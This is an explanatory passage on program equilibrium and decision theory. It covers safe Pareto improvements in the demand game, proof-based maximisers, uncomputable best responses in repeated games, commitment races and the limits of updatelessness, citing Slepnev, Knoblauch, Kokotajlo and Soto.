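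In the demand game, two players could keep making the same requests but arrange to receive 2 dollars each whenever those requests add up to more than 10. If A asks for 6 and B asks for 5, each then gets 2 dollars instead of nothing. If their requests are compatible, they receive the same amounts as before. Neither player has to accept the other's view of fairness.

The promise to keep making the same requests is essential. For example, a player might be choosing between asking for 5 and asking for 6, against an opponent who will ask for either 4 or 5. Without a guarantee, asking for 6 is better on average only if the opponent asks for 4 with a probability above 5/6. If the player is guaranteed 2 dollars after a clash, that threshold falls to 3/4. Players who responded to this change would clash more often, and some could end up worse off than before.

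The 2 dollars could also weaken punishment. If "return 9" received them too, a program could give in to it at most 3/7 of the time, instead of 5/9, without making "return 9" profitable. So a program should offer this protection only to opponents that would have made the same requests without it, and it has to check this by reading their code.

The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that safe Pareto improvements could prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, since they make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power. But it warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might already have made commitments that are incompatible with such an improvement, or might act in ways that remove the other side's incentive to agree to one.

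## Why no general algorithm is known

Every program described so far that does well against its own copies relies on something its programmer supplied, such as a target outcome or a rule for what is fair. Nobody has written a general algorithm, which would take any payoff table and any opponent's code and work out for itself when to cooperate, when to punish and how much to ask for. Some of the obstacles have been proved as theorems, while others are supported by arguments or by failures to find a method.

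### Opponents that penalise an algorithm for its code

As described earlier, someone can write an opponent that defects only against one chosen program. A decision problem can single out an algorithm A in the same way. In the notation of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, agent() is a program that returns an action, and world() is a program that runs agent() and returns a payoff. Suppose world() first compares the text of agent() with the text of A, and returns 0 if they are identical and 10 otherwise. A gets 0 whatever it does, while a copy of A with an added comment gets 10. Since someone can write such a world() for any algorithm, no algorithm is best on every decision problem.

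The theorem means that we can't identify the right general algorithm by asking which one gets the best result in every situation. It doesn't rule out an algorithm A that is a best response to itself, because that depends only on what programs earn against A.

A common response is to consider only *fair* decision problems, in which the payoff depends on what an agent chooses and not on how it arrives at the choice. Newcomb's problem is fair, since the demon rewards anyone who would take one box, whatever their reasons. In Slepnev's version, world() runs agent() once to determine whether the million goes in the box and again to determine which boxes the agent takes.

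Fair problems of this kind have a simple solution. An agent can replace every call to agent() with a fixed action, run world() once for each action, and return the action with the highest payoff. A commenter described this method and asked what Slepnev's much more elaborate agent added. Slepnev admitted that it added little, except that his agent would detect a second program in world() that provably returned the same value as agent().

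But the restriction excludes many encounters between programs that read each other's code. CliqueBot is unfair because it cooperates with one cooperator and defects against another when only their texts differ. The grounded FairBot is fair because its probability of cooperating depends only on its opponent's probability of cooperating. FairBot is a borderline case because it cooperates with every program that it can prove will cooperate with it, but defects against cooperators whose behaviour is too hard to prove.

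PrudentBot also considers what its opponent would do against "output Defect". This is fair only if choices in hypothetical encounters count. If they all count, the restriction rules out much less, because a long enough list of hypothetical choices can identify an algorithm almost as well as its text can.

Considering only fair problems doesn't exclude exploiters either. Constant programs such as "return 9" ignore their opponent's code, so playing against one is a fair problem, and the leader-payoff argument still applies. In Chicken and the demand game, no algorithm that solves every fair problem optimally can be a best response to itself.

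### A maximiser that searches for proofs

Slepnev's 2010 agent finds out how the payoff depends on its action by proving theorems:

1. It checks every proof up to a certain length, looking for statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u".
2. Among the statements it has proved, it finds the one with the highest u.
3. It returns the action a from that statement.

In Newcomb's problem, the algorithm can easily prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one.

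The agent is deterministic and will take one box. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion" is true. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take both boxes and get a thousand, making the statement false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof.

For the same reason, the agent can't prove in advance what it will choose. Suppose it found a short proof that it would take one box. With one more step, it could prove that taking both yields a billion, and it would then take both. A proof of its choice does exist, since one could run the program and write down every step, but that proof is longer than any the agent checks.

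A commenter asked why the agent couldn't use its two theorems about the boxes to rule out taking both. To do so, the agent would first have to know that it wouldn't later find a proof of a higher payoff for taking both. The commenter realised that this follows only if arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

A single agent can choose well even if it cannot predict itself. Two maximisers have a harder problem because each has to predict the other. Slepnev warned in the post that his method would fail if one agent used it to reason about another.

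Suppose that A and B are both maximisers of this kind, with different texts, and that they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. To conclude that cooperating pays 3, A has to prove that B cooperates if A does. B will cooperate only if

- its search finds a proof that cooperating pays 3;
- its search finds no proof that defecting pays more.

Löb's theorem may help with the first condition, as it does for two FairBots. The second condition is that a search fails. If the search is unlimited, A can prove that it fails only from stronger axioms than B's, as in PrudentBot's second test, and B would then need still stronger axioms to reason about A. If the search is limited, a proof that it fails exists but may be too long for A to find. PrudentBot has the same difficulty with its own copy.

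FairBot avoids the second condition because it cooperates as soon as it finds a proof, without checking whether another action might pay more.

Two maximisers with the same text can also avoid it if they are in identical positions. There is a short proof that they will act alike, and so that cooperating yields 3 points and defecting yields 1, so both cooperate. This proof fails when the payoffs are asymmetric. If mutual cooperation gives player 1 three points and player 2 four, the programs are trying to prove different statements about payoffs, and sharing a method no longer shows that they will act alike. In other asymmetric games, the players shouldn't act alike. To divide $10 into $6 and $4, for example, they have to connect one player's request for $6 with the other's request for $4.

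Slepnev suggested fixing a fair outcome in advance and using Löb's theorem to coordinate on it, which would avoid this problem. But such a program no longer computes its action from its payoffs, and the programmer still has to choose the outcome without an agreed rule.

Another idea is to replace proofs with probabilities. A commenter imagined a function that estimates how likely each statement is to be true, so that the agent can maximise its expected payoff. Suppose that action 1 gives a payoff of 1,000 and action 2 gives 5. The function assigns a probability of 99 per cent to both "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because its "if" part is false. So a function can assign high probability only to true statements and still lead the agent to get 995 less than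 it could have.

A theorem limits what the agent can prove about itself, but the case against cooperation is an argument about one design, so a different kind of maximiser might do better.

### Best responses that no program can compute

Even a maximiser that didn't rely on proofs would have to find the best response to whatever program it faced, and no algorithm can always do this. Suppose the rules of Chicken treat a program that never halts as if it had swerved. For any program P, a player can submit "run P, and go straight if it halts". The best response is to swerve if P halts and to go straight if it doesn't. An algorithm that always found the best response could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

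In this example the best response is a constant program, and the only difficulty is finding which one. In a game repeated forever, there may be no program that plays the best response. A strategy in such a game specifies an action after every possible history, and it is *computable* if some program can work out those actions. Players may care about their long-run average payoff (the *limit of means*) or a discounted total, in which later rounds count for less.

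Knoblauch studied the first case in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994). According to Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, she constructed two computable strategies, one that has no best response and another that has a best response but no computable one.

A simplified strategy shows how the second kind of result is possible. It numbers all programs and uses some rounds to ask its opponent about them:

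1. In rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it asks what the next program on the list outputs when given its own number. If the opponent cooperates, that counts as the answer "zero", and if it defects, as "something else".
2. Between questions, it keeps running the programs it has asked about, a few more steps each round. If one of them halts and shows that the opponent's answer was wrong, the strategy defects forever.
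3. Until then, it always cooperates.

Each round takes a finite amount of computation, so the strategy is computable. If a program never halts, either answer is safe. An opponent that never gives a wrong answer can defect in all the other rounds and average 5, because the questions become too rare to affect the average.

But every program that answers the questions gets at least one wrong. Someone can write a second program that looks up the first program's answer about it and does the opposite, and this second program is on the list. Every computable opponent therefore eventually gives a wrong answer that exposes it, and it averages at most 1 in the long run.

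Knoblauch's strategy averages 0 against its best response, so a player would have little reason to use it. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) note in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* that the strategy is also not known to be part of a Nash equilibrium.

Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a similar result for discounted payoffs. It covers a large class of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which rational players earn less than they would if both were forced to act irrationally. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, the strategies in this result also have to form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The other player in such an equilibrium must use an uncomputable strategy, since no computable one is a best response.

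Dargaj and Simonsen found exactly which games have this problem when players care about their long-run average. A player may face a computable strategy with no computable best response if the highest payoff in that player's table is above their minmax value, where the minmax value considers only pure strategies. All four of the games discussed earlier qualify:

| Game | Highest payoff | Minmax value |
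|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 |
| Chicken | 5 | 1 |
| Demand game | 10 | 0 |

Rock–Paper–Scissors doesn't qualify, because the best reply earns 1 whatever the opponent throws. The opponent therefore can't reward or punish earlier moves, so a player only needs to predict the next throw. A sequel, *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for discounted payoffs when players are patient enough.

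A computable best response may still take too long to find. Fortnow and Whang describe a simple machine that defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. If the sequence is 20 moves long, an opponent who doesn't know it may need more than a million rounds to find it. In a program game, the opponent could read the sequence in the code. But reading the code doesn't help against a strategy with no computable best response, and Fortnow and Whang show that such a strategy can run in polynomial time per round.

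Limits on computation can also make a problem easier. Earlier work suggested that finding an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game was intractable. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that it can be done in polynomial time if the players themselves are limited to polynomial-time computation and can use public-key encryption.

These theorems rule out a program that responds optimally to every opponent. They don't affect CliqueBot or programs that punish with the minmax strategy, because these never have to predict a stranger's action, but they are a problem for mild punishment, which does require such predictions.

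### Commitments made too early

Punishment works only if a program commits to it before meeting an exploiter, but the exploiter can commit early too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when each agent tries to commit before the others. Agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose, threaten anyone who is likely to give in. They also give in to credible threats themselves, so whichever agent commits first can largely control what the other does.

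Agents learn about one another gradually, and "first" here refers to a point in that learning rather than to clock time. When an agent chooses, it gives in to the commitments it already knows about, so an agent can gain an advantage by committing before it has thought about its opponent. The program "return 9" is an extreme case because it never thinks about its opponent. Submitting programs simultaneously doesn't prevent this race, because programmers can still decide how much to think about one another before they write their code.

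Agents that commit early may make bad commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war. Similarly, in the earlier debt example, both players get nothing if player 1 insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share of about $7.14 and player 2 on the Nash share of $4.

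One could object that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI system could bind itself much more firmly by changing its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

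Wei Dai commented on the post that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that everyone else who had worked on it seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained how he would handle a particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that explanation into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

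Kokotajlo suggested giving an ordinary maximiser a rule against any action it classifies as letting itself be exploited. Another commenter objected that potential exploiters could reason the same way and adopt their own rule against compromise. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent with such a rule might still suffer if others had already committed to harming anyone who resisted them.

### Whether updatelessness solves the problem

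An updateless agent seems able to avoid these traps, since it doesn't abandon a good policy just because someone has already made a threat. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this is not enough. He begins with a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*, in which a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid him after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying just costs you $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

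Now suppose the stranger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is even. An agent that doesn't know the digit would like to have a policy of paying. An agent that has already calculated it, and lets its choice depend on the result, won't pay if the digit is even. So calculating the digit can have the same effect as seeing the coin land. This matters in a program game because what an opponent's code will do is also a mathematical fact, which an agent can learn just by thinking.

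In Chicken, for example, swerving for a driver who has committed to going straight avoids a crash but rewards such commitments. Soto sees a basic trade-off between using information to respond well and ignoring it to avoid manipulation. An updateless agent makes this trade-off using its initial beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose two drivers each believe the other has a 98 per cent chance of noticing a commitment to go straight and swerving. Each expects to earn 2.9 on average by committing, more than the 2 they would each get if both swerved, so both commit and get −100.

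Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it can respond to new information in whatever way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent still has to decide which information its actions should depend on. Agents with different initial beliefs may decide differently and fail to coordinate. An agent can't learn everything first and then choose what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

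Another commenter proposed that agents should take account of everything they work out by reasoning and be updateless only about what they observe, so that they would have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that one can always separate reasoning from observation, and that all other agents would give up the advantage of committing before thinking things through.

Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent agents will converge on the same degree of updatelessness, though he thinks particular agents may turn out to have beliefs that let them coordinate well. He doesn't claim to have proved the problem insoluble.

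The reply closest to Slepnev's idea came from a commenter who argued that we should treat the choice of a decision theory as a strategic move. If Alice and Bob submit programs for Chicken, the commenter proposed, Alice's program should first try to agree with Bob's on the outcome that is best for both, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves. If that fails, it should punish Bob mildly by keeping his average payoff a little below what he would get from the outcome that Alice considers best for both. With this policy, Alice can safely learn that Bob has committed to going straight, because knowing this doesn't make her program swerve every time.

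Soto agreed that seeing the choice strategically was important, but didn't think this solved the problem. Bob might disagree with Alice about what is best for both of them, and might punish programs that don't follow his view. Alice and Bob would then treat each other as exploiters, and whether Alice should hold firm would depend on how likely she thought Bob was to give way.
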